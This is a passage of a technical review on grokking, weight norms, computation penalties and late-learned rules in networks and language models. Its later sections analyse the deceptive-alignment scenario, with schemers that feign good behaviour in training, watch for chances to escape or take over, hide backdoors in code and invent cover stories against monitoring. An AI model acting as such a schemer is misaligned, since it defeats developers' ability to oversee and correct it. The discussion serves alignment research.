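Weight decay changes several things at once, so Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, controlled the norm directly. They trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 59 and measured its total weight norm when it generalised under ordinary training, which was about 54.6. They then repeated the runs with the same starting weights and data. After the network had memorised the training set, they rescaled all its weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. The table gives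 the median number of steps until the network generalised:

| Norm held at | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 times the usual value | 1,492 | 587 |
| The usual value | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 times | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 times | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks could generalise at every norm in the table, so no particular norm is necessary. Higher norms delayed generalisation. Over most of the range, each increase of a tenth of the usual value roughly doubled the time it took. If training had stopped at 20,000 steps, a norm of 1.30 times the usual value would have seemed to prevent generalisation. Changing the norm once, without holding it fixed afterwards, had little effect because training soon brought it back.

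This is good evidence that the norm helps to cause the delay in these networks. The rescaling undoes the shrinkage from weight decay, so a fall in total norm can't explain why the networks generalised. Efficiency could still explain it, because at a fixed norm, shifting weight from a memorising circuit to a more efficient one produces larger scores and so a lower training loss.

It is less clear why a high norm slows learning so much. Larger weights make each update smaller relative to the weights, but at 1.30 times the usual norm the updates are only about a quarter smaller, while the delay is seven times as long. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened the delay by less than half. The norm might also affect how hard it is to find the general circuit, in which case an experiment on the norm doesn't separate preference from search.

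The effect also depends on the architecture, and was steeper in a small attention model without layer normalisation. With layer normalisation, which makes the size of most weights irrelevant to the output, keeping the norm of a single group of weights high at most roughly doubled the delay. On sparse parity, the delay from a high norm only partly reappeared.

### Other penalties and learning rules

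Penalties other than weight decay can cause grokking. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained a network on addition modulo 97 with a penalty on either the sum of the absolute weights (the ℓ₁ norm) or the sum of each weight matrix's singular values (the nuclear norm). An ℓ₁ penalty favours solutions in which most weights are zero. A nuclear-norm penalty favours matrices of low rank, which combine their inputs in only a few independent ways. Both penalties produced grokking, and weaker penalties lengthened the delay. With the ℓ₁ penalty, the Euclidean norm of the weights rose while the network generalised.

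The choice of penalty can change which solution training favours. Suppose a linear model has weights a and b, the data require a + 2b = 2, and the true solution is a = 0 and b = 1. Weight decay favours a = 0.4 and b = 0.8, because the squares then add up to 0.8 instead of 1. The ℓ₁ penalty favours the true solution, because its absolute values add up to 1 instead of 1.2. In sparse problems of this kind, Notsawo and colleagues find that the ℓ₁ penalty leads to late generalisation, while weight decay alone doesn't lead to generalisation however large the initial weights are.

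In their general theorem, the model first fits the data near its starting point, then moves toward the solution that the penalty favours. The second stage takes a time inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate and the penalty's strength. The model generalises late only if the favoured solution is the one that generalises. Deeper linear networks could find the sparse or low-rank solution without any explicit penalty, because gradient descent already tends toward it in these networks.

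Sparsity and low rank are more directly related to using less computation than small weights are, because a machine could skip the zeros or use smaller matrices. But in these experiments the researchers made training favour sparse or low-rank solutions, so the results show that networks can learn such solutions but don't establish that ordinary training favours them.

Even among general circuits, the number of active parts can depend on details of the training rule. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) scaled the gradient for each neuron separately while a network learned addition modulo 31. This changed how unevenly the neurons contributed to the final circuit. When weight decay was scaled by the same factor, the circuit came out as in ordinary training, with 92 neurons nearly unused. The balance between gradient and decay therefore determined how many neurons the network used, whereas a fixed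 preference for using few neurons wouldn't depend on that balance. The contributions became uneven during the grokking delay and changed little afterwards.

### In-context learning that fades

Sometimes a network finds a general method and then loses it, even though the training data stay the same. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labelled images followed by one to be labelled. Some of the eight showed the same character as the image to be labelled, so the network could copy their label, which is a form of in-context learning. But each character had the same label throughout training, so the network could instead store all 1,600 labels in its weights.

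To see which method the network was using, the researchers gave the characters new labels, 0 or 1, assigned at random in each test sequence, so that only a network that read the labels from the context could score above 50%. Accuracy on this test rose early in training and later fell, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier experiments had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, but these ran for up to 50 million. Wider networks kept the ability for longer, but deeper ones did not.

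A moderate penalty on squared weights stopped in-context learning from fading for as long as the researchers trained, and the network then relied less on stored labels. This suggests that in-context learning needs a smaller weight norm than memorising does, as Varma and colleagues had proposed. Something other than the norm must therefore have favoured stored labels when there was no penalty. A preference for less computation seems to fit well, because recalling a stored label doesn't require a search through the context. But the researchers suggested that attention never matches two images perfectly, which leaves a small error that the network can avoid by memorising.

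*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examined a smaller version, with two attention layers, 12,800 characters and two labelled images in the context. The strategy that replaced in-context learning was a hybrid. The network had learned which label belongs to each character, but the label still had to appear in the context for the network to copy it, which it did regardless of which image the label was paired with.

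The second layer did almost the same work in both strategies, but the first layer changed. Its attention heads had linked each label to the image before it, and later attended mostly to the current position. The network still depended on its first layer after this change. Cutting one kind of connection between the layers reduced its accuracy from 98.7% to 59.3%, and cutting another reduced it to 57.5%, where guessing gives 50%. A preference for shallow computation should have removed that dependence, because a one-layer network can learn the hybrid strategy.

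The shared second layer also explains why in-context learning appeared at all. Networks trained on data that only in-context learning could solve stayed on a long plateau, but they learned quickly if given the second layer of a network that had ended training with the hybrid strategy. The hybrid strategy, which training eventually favoured, thus made in-context learning easier to find first, so the order in which strategies appear is poor evidence of which one training favours in the end.

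To explain why the hybrid won, the researchers built a toy model in which the two strategies share some parts and compete over others. A small constant in the model slightly raises the loss from in-context learning, even when the network has learned it perfectly. In-context learning, the faster strategy, then appears first but later gives way to the other, whereas it persists if the constant is zero. The researchers therefore changed the data so that the context contained exactly the same image as the question, instead of another drawing of the same character. This allowed an exact match, and in-context learning persisted. In a 12-layer network, where in-context learning normally fades very slowly, it also showed no sign of fading with the changed data.

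A small difference in achievable loss best explains the reversal, because both strategies were still available and the network was the same size. Anyone who instead proposes a general preference for stored answers, or for less computation, would have to explain why exact copies in the context removed that preference.

### Late collapse

A network can also lose accuracy long after grokking without switching to a known alternative solution. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained a three-layer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, with initial weights eight times their usual size and no weight decay. Test accuracy rose after about 100,000 steps, peaked at around a million steps, and had fallen to about 50% by 10 million, while training accuracy remained perfect. With weight decay, test accuracy fell only slightly. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse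 in Grokking* (2026), Prakash and Martin report a similar collapse in a transformer trained on modular addition.

Their proposed cause is a distortion in the weights that they call a correlation trap. To detect one, they shuffle the entries of a weight matrix, which should make it look random, and then search for directions in which the shuffled matrix is still far stronger than a random one. A few very large entries or a shift in the average weight can produce such directions. The digit networks had no traps at peak accuracy, but averaged 7.5 in the first layer after the collapse. The strongest pattern in that layer had also come to resemble a particular digit, which suggests that the network was fitting individual training images.

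The evidence for this cause is only correlational, because Prakash and Martin did not remove the traps to see whether accuracy recovered. Networks with weight decay also developed a few traps, with little loss of accuracy. The softmax rounding problem can't be the cause in the digit networks, because they used a squared-error loss and double-precision arithmetic.

This differs from ungrokking, since the training set never shrank. Varma and colleagues' theory relies on weight decay, so it doesn't predict this in the digit networks either. There is also no sign that the later solution needs less computation. So if a general algorithm disappears during very long training, that isn't enough to show that the network has returned to one that needs less computation.

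### Putting a price on computation

In all these experiments, the training objective depends on errors and sometimes on the weights. Developers can also penalize computation directly. Alex Graves's adaptive computation time (2016) lets a recurrent network take several internal steps on each input and adds a penalty to the loss for each step. Among other tasks, Graves tested it on the parity of up to 64 numbers that the network received all at once. Networks restricted to a single step got almost 40% of the answers wrong. With a small penalty per step, networks took more steps and made few errors, but with larger penalties they made more errors again.

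Here, training does trade accuracy against computation. But these networks trained with the penalty on computation from the start, so a high penalty may have stopped them from finding the longer procedure, rather than making them abandon one they had already learned.

A length penalty is the usual way to discourage extra computation in language models that write out their reasoning. Moonshot AI used one to train Kimi k1.5 (2025). During reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question. Among the correct answers, the shortest gets a length bonus of 0.5 and the longest a penalty of 0.5, with the others in between. A wrong answer never gets a bonus. The developers multiply this length score by a chosen factor and add it to the main reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

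Under this rule, it is possible to calculate when a heuristic would pay. Suppose the factor is c, a step-by-step method is always right but always gives the longest answer, and a heuristic always gives the shortest answer and is right with probability p. The method earns 1 − c/2 on average and the heuristic earns p(1 + c/2), so the heuristic wins if

p > (1 − c/2) / (1 + c/2).

With c = 0.2, the heuristic has to be right about 82% of the time to beat a method that is always right. Without a length penalty, it could never do so. Even a modest length penalty can therefore favour an inaccurate heuristic, provided it usually works on the training questions.

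A model trained with a length penalty might not switch methods, since it could also shorten its answers by cutting repetition. Kimi k1.5's developers first trained it without the penalty, which could slow early learning, and added it later. A test of compute preference would need a similar order, but accuracy and answer length don't show whether the model kept its method.

No study seems to have started with a network that had a verified step-by-step algorithm, gradually increased a penalty on computation, and checked inside the network for a return to a heuristic. Ungrokking comes closest, but there the penalty is on weight norm, and Tsilivis and colleagues' four-layer networks couldn't have kept their step-by-step algorithm without the written steps. A better test would leave enough layers or written steps for either solution, and remove the penalty once the heuristic had returned. If the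 algorithm then came back quickly, the network would probably have kept most of it, but if it took as long as the first time, training would have had to find it again.

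## Late-learned rules in language data and language models

English question formation is a natural case in which a heuristic and a general rule both fit most of the data. "The dog will chase the cat that can swim" becomes a question when "will" moves to the front. Two rules give this result. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, and the hierarchical rule, which English follows, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results for "The dog that can swim will bark". The hierarchical rule produces "Will the dog that can swim bark?", while the linear rule produces "Can the dog that swim will bark?"

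### Hierarchical rules after long training

In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on 100,000 examples that fit both the linear and the hierarchical rule, then tested them on sentences that only the hierarchical rule gets right. They did the same for a task on verb endings, where the linear rule makes the verb agree with the nearest noun instead of its subject. The networks had 2 to 10 layers and trained for 300,000 steps, with ten random seeds per depth.

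Accuracy on new sentences of the training kind soon levelled off. Earlier studies had stopped training at that point and concluded that ordinary transformers fail to learn the hierarchical rule. Average accuracy on the test sentences was then below 40% for questions and below 50% for verbs, even at the best depth. By the end of the full run, it had risen to nearly 90% for questions and nearly 80% for verbs. Murty and colleagues call this structural grokking. It differs from ordinary grokking because the network already handles new examples of the training kind, and only its success on a different kind comes late. The earlier studies support Ootani's recommendation to treat a run that has not generalised within its budget as unfinished rather than failed.

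Most runs succeeded at intermediate depths, while the shallowest and deepest networks rarely or never did. Two layers may be too few for the hierarchical rule, but ten should be enough if six are. The deeper networks therefore failed either because the rule was hard to find or because training was biased towards another solution, and we can't tell which from accuracy. The weight norm grew in every network, so a falling norm doesn't explain the late improvement. The shallow networks had the largest norms per layer and never generalised.

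How closely a tree-shaped computation could reproduce what the network did was a better predictor of generalisation. This score was highest at the depth that generalised best. Even the networks that failed developed trees close to the correct syntax, so they had learned much of the structure without using it to choose the right verb.

### What the rest of the data reward

Both rules fit every training question, so the questions alone are unlikely to make a network switch. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found that other sentences in the same dataset, which the network only has to repeat, can make it switch. Some of these have a clause between the subject and its verb, like "that can swim" in the example above. Linguists call this centre embedding. To predict the verb in "The dogs that chase the cat sleep", a network has to remember the plural subject "dogs",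 because the nearest noun, "cat", is singular.

Qin and colleagues trained networks from 50 random seeds on each version of the data. All of them were perfect on new sentences of the kind they were trained on. None learned the hierarchical rule when there were no centre-embedded sentences to repeat, but the networks strongly favoured it when all the sentences to repeat were centre-embedded. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) tested the opposite incentive by training on 100,000 ambiguous questions plus 10,000 that fit only the linear rule. Hierarchical accuracy settled at 0% after a few thousand steps. A lack of incentive to learn the hierarchical rule explains both results well.

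Mixed data often made training unstable. Qin and colleagues measured instability as the average absolute change in accuracy over each 2,000 steps. A single jump from 0% to 100% in 300,000 steps gives an average of 0.7 percentage points, while a network that keeps switching between rules has a much higher average. The stable runs all ended at either 100% or 0% accuracy, and with some mixtures, runs with different seeds learned opposite rules. Gradient descent could therefore find both rules, and any preference for the one that needs less computation was too weak to decide the outcome by itself. Detecting a weaker preference would require measuring how many layers and heads each rule uses.

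The same paper attributes the delay in structural grokking to this competition. When one kind of sentence dominated, the networks learned the matching rule without a gradual transition. The outcome also depended on how many different syntax trees the centre-embedded sentences had. With fewer than 5, the networks memorised how to handle those structures. With 5 to 20 they were unstable, and with 50 or more they reliably adopted the hierarchical rule.

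In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024), transformers trained on artificial sequences generated from trees learned in a more orderly progression. They learned correlations between nearby positions first, then those over longer distances, one level of the tree at a time. Distant correlations are usually weaker and may take more layers to use, so either hard search or a preference for less computation would produce this order.

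### Why plateaus are hard to see in language models

Qin and colleagues' sentences use a vocabulary of 72 words, whereas in pretraining a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. It learns many skills at once, and the loss averages over all of them. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a thousand and lowers the loss on those tokens by 2. An average loss of 2.7 then falls by 0.002, or less than 0.1%. Thousands of skills could therefore appear abruptly at different times while the average loss falls smoothly. Plateaus are easier to spot very early in training, when Gopalani and Hu saw that the language models Pythia and OLMo produced repetitive outputs, as their small networks had.

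Pretraining rarely repeats data, so the training loss already measures performance on new text. Researchers looking for grokking therefore need a substitute for the usual gap between training and test accuracy. They also can't assume that a delay seen in a small network will be the same length in a large one. In Ootani's addition tables, the median time to generalise rose from 700 epochs with 12,000 weights to 2,300 with 50 million.

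The choice of score can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. If a model gets each token right 70% of the time, independently of the others, it passes a test that requires six correct tokens in a row only 12% of the time. At 95% per token, it passes 74% of the time.

### Copying from context

This problem affects the main result of Lv, Xie and colleagues' *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024). They trained a 12-layer model with 162 million weights on 40 billion tokens of text. To test copying, they showed it 50 random strings of about 18 tokens, repeated the first 12 tokens of one string, and checked whether the model produced the rest of that string. The training loss settled after 5 billion tokens. Copying accuracy was still low at 10 billion tokens and surged at 15 billion.

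The score may explain some of that abruptness, but it is less likely to explain the long delay. Lv and colleagues also measured how much the model benefited from earlier context in ordinary text. This benefit stopped growing after about 4,000 updates, long before copying accuracy did. The model may first have used context in ways that work for meaningful text and only later learned to copy arbitrary tokens. That would be a shift from a heuristic to a general algorithm, although the measurement doesn't identify the earlier method.

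The timing of copying depended on the number of updates, not the amount of text. Models trained with three different batch sizes all began to copy after around 38,000 updates, although the model with the largest batches had by then read four times as much text as the model with the smallest. If the main obstacle were noise in the gradient, as in the parity proofs, larger batches should have reduced the number of updates needed. The result fits better with slow growth of a circuit whose parts depend on each other. Copying relies on heads in shallower layers that pass information about each token to the next position and on heads in deeper layers that use it, and the copying heads formed in shallow layers first.

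A higher learning rate made copying appear earlier, as both slow growth and norm preference predict. Randomly dropping 10% of the attention during training moved the surge from 15 billion tokens to 10 billion. Weight decay raised the final accuracy, but Lv and colleagues don't report that it made the surge earlier. This is weak evidence against norm preference as the main cause.

### The search for grokking in a 7-billion-parameter model

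Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of the many subnetworks ("experts") in each layer. For each of four domains (maths, code, commonsense and organic chemistry), they compared the loss on 10,000 pretraining samples with accuracy on benchmark questions at ten evenly spaced checkpoints. They counted a sample as memorised once its loss fell below a threshold and stayed close to its final value. The loss on a sample can settle before the model has trained on it, so a "memorised" sample is one the model predicts well but has not necessarily stored.

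The model as a whole never grokked. But when the researchers matched groups of training samples with similar test questions, accuracy on the questions jumped after the loss on the samples had settled, which they call local grokking. The delay was longer for samples whose loss settled later.

Part of this result follows from how the questions were grouped. The researchers sorted them by the checkpoint at which the model's answers became consistently correct, so accuracy within each group has to reach its final level at that checkpoint, even if the model improved gradually overall. The checkpoints are also about 120,000 steps apart, too far to show whether a change was abrupt.

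Li and colleagues also tracked which experts processed each sample. After the loss had settled, different samples took more similar routes through the model, and each sample's route became more consistent from layer to layer. In every domain, both measures correlated with benchmark accuracy at 0.92 or higher in absolute value, while training loss predicted accuracy poorly. With so few checkpoints, however, any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly. More similar routes also don't mean less computation, since OLMoE uses the same number of experts for every token.

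### Grammar learned a few hundred steps late

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so pretraining alone may not explain the pattern. Muckatira and colleagues instead tested grammar without fine-tuning. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights on web text for 2,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. Each test compares two sentences that differ in one word, for example "this sketch" in one and "this sketches" in the other. The model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

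To replace the usual training and test sets, they searched the training text for the phrase that contains the contrast. A pair counts as exposed if either version of its phrase appears there word for word, and as unexposed otherwise. The table shows how many steps later the unexposed pairs reached 80% accuracy in three runs of the 60-million-weight model:

| Grammatical test | Lag in steps | Runs with a significant lag |
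|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun agreement, version 1 | 100–500 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner and noun agreement, version 2 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject and verb agreement, version 1 | 300–500 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb agreement, version 2 | 300–900 | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past participles | 500–600 | 3 of 3 |
| "There is" constructions | 400–500 | 3 of 3 |

In one run, the unexposed pairs for the second version of subject-verb agreement never reached 80%, so the table leaves it out. Random splits of the same sizes did not reproduce the significant lags. The scoring doesn't seem to have created the jumps, because the difference in log-probability between the two sentences mostly rose over the same period. The overall training loss fell smoothly throughout.

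The six tests in the table come from a collection of 67. The researchers excluded 19 because the model did well almost immediately and 27 because it never reached 80%, then applied further filters to the rest. These six show that such lags occur, but not how common they are.

The lags also don't establish that the model first stored phrases and then learned a rule, because word frequency could explain some of the lag. Phrases that appear in the training text tend to contain common words, which a model probably learns earlier. And a pair counts as exposed even if its phrase first appears after the model has begun to answer correctly.

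A few of the model's attention heads began to attend more to the word that determines the correct form. The difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences spread over more independent directions after the transition, whereas the effective rank in Truong's arithmetic networks kept falling after they grokked. The wider spread does not suggest that the model moved to a smaller circuit, although rank does not directly measure computation.

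### Reasoning without written steps

Grammatical agreement takes little sequential computation. Compute preference makes a stronger prediction about problems that need several steps, which a model can either write out or work through internally in a single pass. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models reason better without written steps as the perplexity of their base model (the model that pretraining produces) falls. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average loss, so reducing the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 lowers perplexity from 7.4 to 6.7. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposes perplexity as a common measure of pretraining progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

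Some changes to the architecture can also improve unwritten reasoning. A post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gives looped transformers as an example and collects further evidence of the link between this ability and perplexity.

These findings suggest that models acquire more internal multi-step computation as pretraining improves, much as small transformers learn to chain two facts late in training. Any preference for shallow computation must be weak enough for better pretraining to overcome, though it could still slow the process. A model with lower perplexity may have more layers to run a deep procedure, more training in which to find one, or both. It may also recall facts that another model would have to work out. Because the comparison is between models, it doesn't show when a procedure appeared within a training run, or how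 suddenly.

Observation alone can't show whether language models learn a procedure late because it is hard to find or because training favors procedures that use less computation. In ordinary text, the procedures that need many steps are probably also the ones that are rarely useful and whose parts do little on their own. Any of these properties could explain why models learn them late, and more frequent checkpoints would only date the learning more precisely. Separating the causes would require interventions during pretraining, like the hints and continued training that researchers have used on small networks.

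## The alignment argument from the cost of computation

AI safety researchers care whether training favours less computation because that preference might protect against deceptive alignment. In that scenario, a model has a goal its developers didn't intend and behaves well during training only so that training won't change the goal. It plans to pursue the goal later, when nobody can correct it. Tests of behaviour may not expose it, because it behaves the same in training as an honest model. But a deceptive model has more to work out, so a training process that favours less computation might select against it.

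In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Evan Hubinger (2022) argues that planning to deceive is "one step removed" from planning the training task. Honest and deceptive models both have to plan how to do the task, but a deceptive model also has to conclude that doing it serves its own goal.

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* calls such models schemers and breaks down the extra reasoning they need. A schemer has to decide that doing well in training will bring it power later, and it has to keep checking whether the time has come to escape or take over. It may also undermine its developers in the meantime, for example by hiding backdoors in code. Carlsmith thinks a capable model could make the initial decision quite easily. Checking for opportunities could take much more thought if developers monitor the model closely and set traps for it, and active sabotage would also require convincing cover stories.

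Carlsmith also estimates how much computation scheming would take. In a model with 1,000 layers that can take up to 10,000 sequential steps per input, a ten-step decision to play along would use about 0.1% of the available computation. A schemer's goal may be simpler, but he guesses that an honest goal would need at most an extra 0.0001% of a very large model's parameters. He concludes that the extra computation probably outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal. However, the two percentages measure different things, and he describes the calculation as hazy. Both effects could also be too small to matter if selection during training is weak.

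### Average and worst-case cost

Whether a speed prior penalises deception depends partly on whether it counts the average number of steps or the largest number on any input. Suppose an honest program takes 20, 40, 60 and 100 steps on four tasks. A deceptive program spends ten extra steps scheming on each of the three easier tasks and behaves like the honest one on the hardest. Both take at most 100 steps, so a penalty on the worst case treats them equally. The honest program averages 55 steps and the deceptive one 62.5, so a penalty on the average favours the honest program.

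An ordinary transformer is closer to the worst-case version. Its number of layers limits the sequential computation in each pass, but an easy input may leave many of those layers free for other reasoning. Developers could instead penalise average computation by letting the network answer from an early layer and rewarding it for doing so, or by adding a penalty for each token of written reasoning.

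A strong enough penalty on time favours a lookup table, which is useless on new inputs. Hubinger gives the less extreme example of a program that predicts how spheres bounce around in a box. If only neighbouring spheres collide during training, the fastest program never checks for other collisions, and it fails once the spheres mix. To avoid this, a speed prior also has to favour simple programs. But an honest program may need a longer description than a deceptive one, and nobody knows whether the time it saves would outweigh the extra length.

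Memory weakens the argument further. A model that has concluded that it should do well in training can store that conclusion and look it up, which takes far less time than deriving it again. Carlsmith points out that this could work against the schemer, because once the stored conclusion produces good behaviour by itself, training might keep it and remove the goal that led to it.

Hubinger doubts that a speed prior can solve these problems on its own. But he thinks moving toward one would probably make models safer, though it might make them less capable.

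### Small circuits that contain a search

Hubinger (2019) argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that even a perfect preference for small circuits might not rule out deception. Suppose a circuit has to solve thousands of classification problems, each defined by a few labelled examples in the input. A table of answers grows with every problem added. At some point a circuit can be smaller if it instead contains a learning algorithm, which finds a policy (a rule for how to act) for the current problem and then runs it.

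Selection for small circuits keeps this learning algorithm's computation low, but doesn't necessarily do the same for the policies it finds. A fast search stops at a policy it can reach quickly, and that policy may be deceptive or slower to run than others.

The formal argument starts with a set of tasks that the smallest circuit solves by this kind of search, and assumes that the search finds a deceptive policy on one of them. It then combines the tasks into one large task, whose starting state determines which of the original tasks the circuit faces. The performance requirement is the same, so the same circuit is still the smallest, and it still behaves deceptively when it faces the task for which the search finds a deceptive policy.

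The conclusion depends mostly on the assumptions. One commenter observed that the proof never uses the fact that the circuit searches, and that it works equally well for any property other than deception. Another asked why the smallest circuit would search at all. If minimising computation removes the reasoning needed for deception, they argued, it should also remove the search and leave the finished policy built in. Hubinger replied that some sets of tasks are too broad for a built-in policy. For example, he would be surprised if anything found the minimum of an arbitrary convex function faster than a method like gradient descent.

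This is a good argument against treating a speed prior as a guarantee, but it doesn't show that small circuits are usually deceptive. That depends on what their internal searches tend to find. Hubinger expects a fast search to find simple policies because they are easy to specify, but some searches don't find the simplest solution first. Gradient descent, for example, should find the staircase function much sooner than the four-bit parity, although the parity is shorter to write down. If the internal search resembles gradient descent, its results will depend on which partial solutions help it make progress, as well as on simplicity.

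### Lower reward or a separate bias

Carlsmith notes that the extra reasoning could count against a schemer either by lowering its reward or because training favours faster computation for its own sake. Carlsmith also complains that writers are often vague about the sense in which gradient descent is supposed to select for simplicity.

Experiments on delayed discovery mainly provide evidence about the separate bias. In several of them, two solutions fit the training data equally well. BERT learned a shortcut for chains of equations even though it had enough layers to solve them step by step, and networks that differed only in their random seeds learned opposite rules for forming English questions. Reward can't explain these choices, so they can be evidence of other preferences in training.

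Whether scheming would lower a model's reward depends on how hard the training tasks are, how much spare capacity the model has and how closely its developers watch it. We can learn very little about this from networks that add numbers modulo 113. Experiments that penalize each step of computation are more relevant, because they make the amount of computation part of the reward.

Scheming also differs from the algorithms that networks discover late, which usually replace a heuristic or a memorised table because they make fewer errors or need smaller weights. Scheming gives a model no such advantage over an honest model with the same abilities. So the fact that gradient descent eventually finds useful algorithms doesn't mean it will find reasoning that contributes nothing to the task.

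None of these experiments trained a model with goals of its own. The networks learned parities, sums, automata and grammar, tasks in which deception would serve no purpose. The results can help predict whether a model will learn multi-step reasoning, but not what it will use that reasoning for.

### The case for a built-in bias toward shallow computation

Several researchers have found signs that training deep networks tends to produce shallow solutions, even without an explicit penalty on computation. In *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022) trained image classifiers of different depths. They defined a network's effective depth as the first layer at which nearly every training image is closer to the average of its own class than to the average of any other. From that layer on, a very simple rule can classify the images.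 On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, every network with eight or more hidden layers had an effective depth of about seven, so the deeper networks did not use more layers to separate the classes.

*The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (Huh et al., 2021) studied effective rank, roughly the number of directions a representation uses. Deeper networks had lower effective rank, both before and after training. In linear networks, this was true even when the researchers found the weights by random search, so gradient descent can't be the only cause.

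Multiplying many matrices explains part of this effect. Suppose each layer of a linear network passes one direction at full strength and another at half strength. After ten layers, the second direction is about a thousand times weaker than the first. Someone who believes in a shallow bias could argue that a computation that needs many independent directions can't pass through many such layers, so it has to finish early.

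The most ambitious theoretical result is in Jacot (2025), *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, which concerns residual networks, where each layer adds something to its input instead of replacing it. Jacot defines a measure of the weights that is roughly the sum of their absolute values, with each weight counting for more if it has a larger effect on the output. When this measure is small, most connections can be removed without changing the output much, leaving a small circuit. Jacot also proves a bound in the other direction, showing that a small circuit can be converted into a network with a small measure. For functions that take a lot of computation to approximate accurately, minimising the measure therefore comes close to minimising the number of gates. If training minimises this measure, it has something like a preference for low computation, even though every pass through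 the network takes the same amount.

### The case against

Galanti and colleagues' own results show that the preference does not hold when it would reduce accuracy. A ten-layer network trained on handwritten digits had an effective depth of five. When they replaced 2% of the labels with random ones, fitting the data required more layers, and the effective depth rose to ten.

This doesn't refute the alignment argument, which requires only a preference between models that perform equally well. A bigger problem is that effective depth measures the layer at which the answer becomes available, not the layer at which the network stops computing. A model could have the correct answer ready at layer seven and reason about something else in later layers, or in parallel with the main task, without changing its effective depth. Galanti and colleagues also trained with weight decay, so a preference for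 small weights may have contributed to their result.

The evidence from rank is even less direct. Huh and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the functions their networks learn are simple. A computation can be very long and still have low rank. For example, tracking a parity one bit at a time takes many steps but stores only one bit. A preference for low rank might therefore favour a long sequential computation over a shallow one.

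They also found that deep networks failed to fit linear functions of high rank, which shallow networks fitted perfectly. This looks at least as much like search difficulty as like a preference, since none of the many training settings they tried solved the problem. Depth is also not the only source of low rank. In *SGD Noise and Implicit Low-Rank Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, Galanti and Poggio (2022) derive low-rank weight matrices from small training batches combined with weight decay.

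Jacot's theory doesn't yet show that training finds small circuits. Proving this for gradient descent is a goal for future work, and ordinary weight decay penalises the squares of the weights instead of Jacot's measure. The guarantee is also far too loose to tell an honest circuit from a deceptive one with 0.1% more gates. If the smallest circuit has 1,000 gates, minimising the measure might give one with around a million, even ignoring constants. The theory is also mainly about the number of gates, so it doesn't establish a preference for low depth.

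Some networks move toward deeper computation as they train. Transformers that had memorised the answers to two-step questions later learned to look up one fact after the other, and looped transformers learned to follow long chains of relations without reward for the intermediate steps. Language models also get better at reasoning without written steps as pretraining improves. If there is a general bias toward shallow computation, it is weak enough for ordinary training to overcome. Nobody has measured whether such a bias is strong enough to remove ten unnecessary steps out of 10,000.

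### What the explanations imply for further training

A model may still rely on heuristics at the end of a training run, although it could in principle plan several steps ahead. If the reason is that planning is hard for training to find, then longer training, better data or a larger model may still produce deliberate reasoning. The loss may not fall noticeably beforehand, since in sparse parity the relevant weights grow throughout the plateau. Written examples of planning could shorten the search, as intermediate labels do for parity. A safety test on one version of the model would then be weak evidence about a version trained for longer.

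If a stable compute preference is the reason, training longer on the same data won't be enough, but changing the data could be, because more accurate predictions can outweigh the preference for less computation. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) describes a similar trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. It treats learning as compression, which minimizes the length of the rule plus the length of the corrections the rule needs on the training data. Suppose a complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut but saves a tenth of a bit per example. The shortcut gives the shorter total with fewer than 10,000 examples, and the complex rule does with more. On a partly synthetic benchmark, neural networks switched features in the order this theory predicts.

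Marty and colleagues measure description length, not running time, but tasks on which heuristics make serious mistakes could outweigh a fixed penalty on computation in a similar way. A model that learned to plan for such tasks would already have most of the machinery that scheming requires. The preference for less computation would then have to select against only the few extra steps that scheming adds, which is much harder than keeping the model from planning at all.

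Norm preference could either favour planning or work against it. A single planning procedure that works on many tasks may need smaller weights than a separate heuristic for each, so weight decay would gradually favour planning. On a narrow set of tasks, the heuristics may need smaller weights. Fine-tuning on those tasks could then weaken a general procedure the model had already learned, as happens when networks lose modular addition after training on too few sums. Neither outcome depends on whether the model uses its planning honestly. A stored decision to play along might add very little to the weight norm, even if the model originally needed a lot of reasoning to reach it.

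If the model keeps its heuristics for lack of incentive, it would start to replace them when developers added tasks on which the heuristics fail. Training on long and varied tasks probably has this effect, even if no one intends it.

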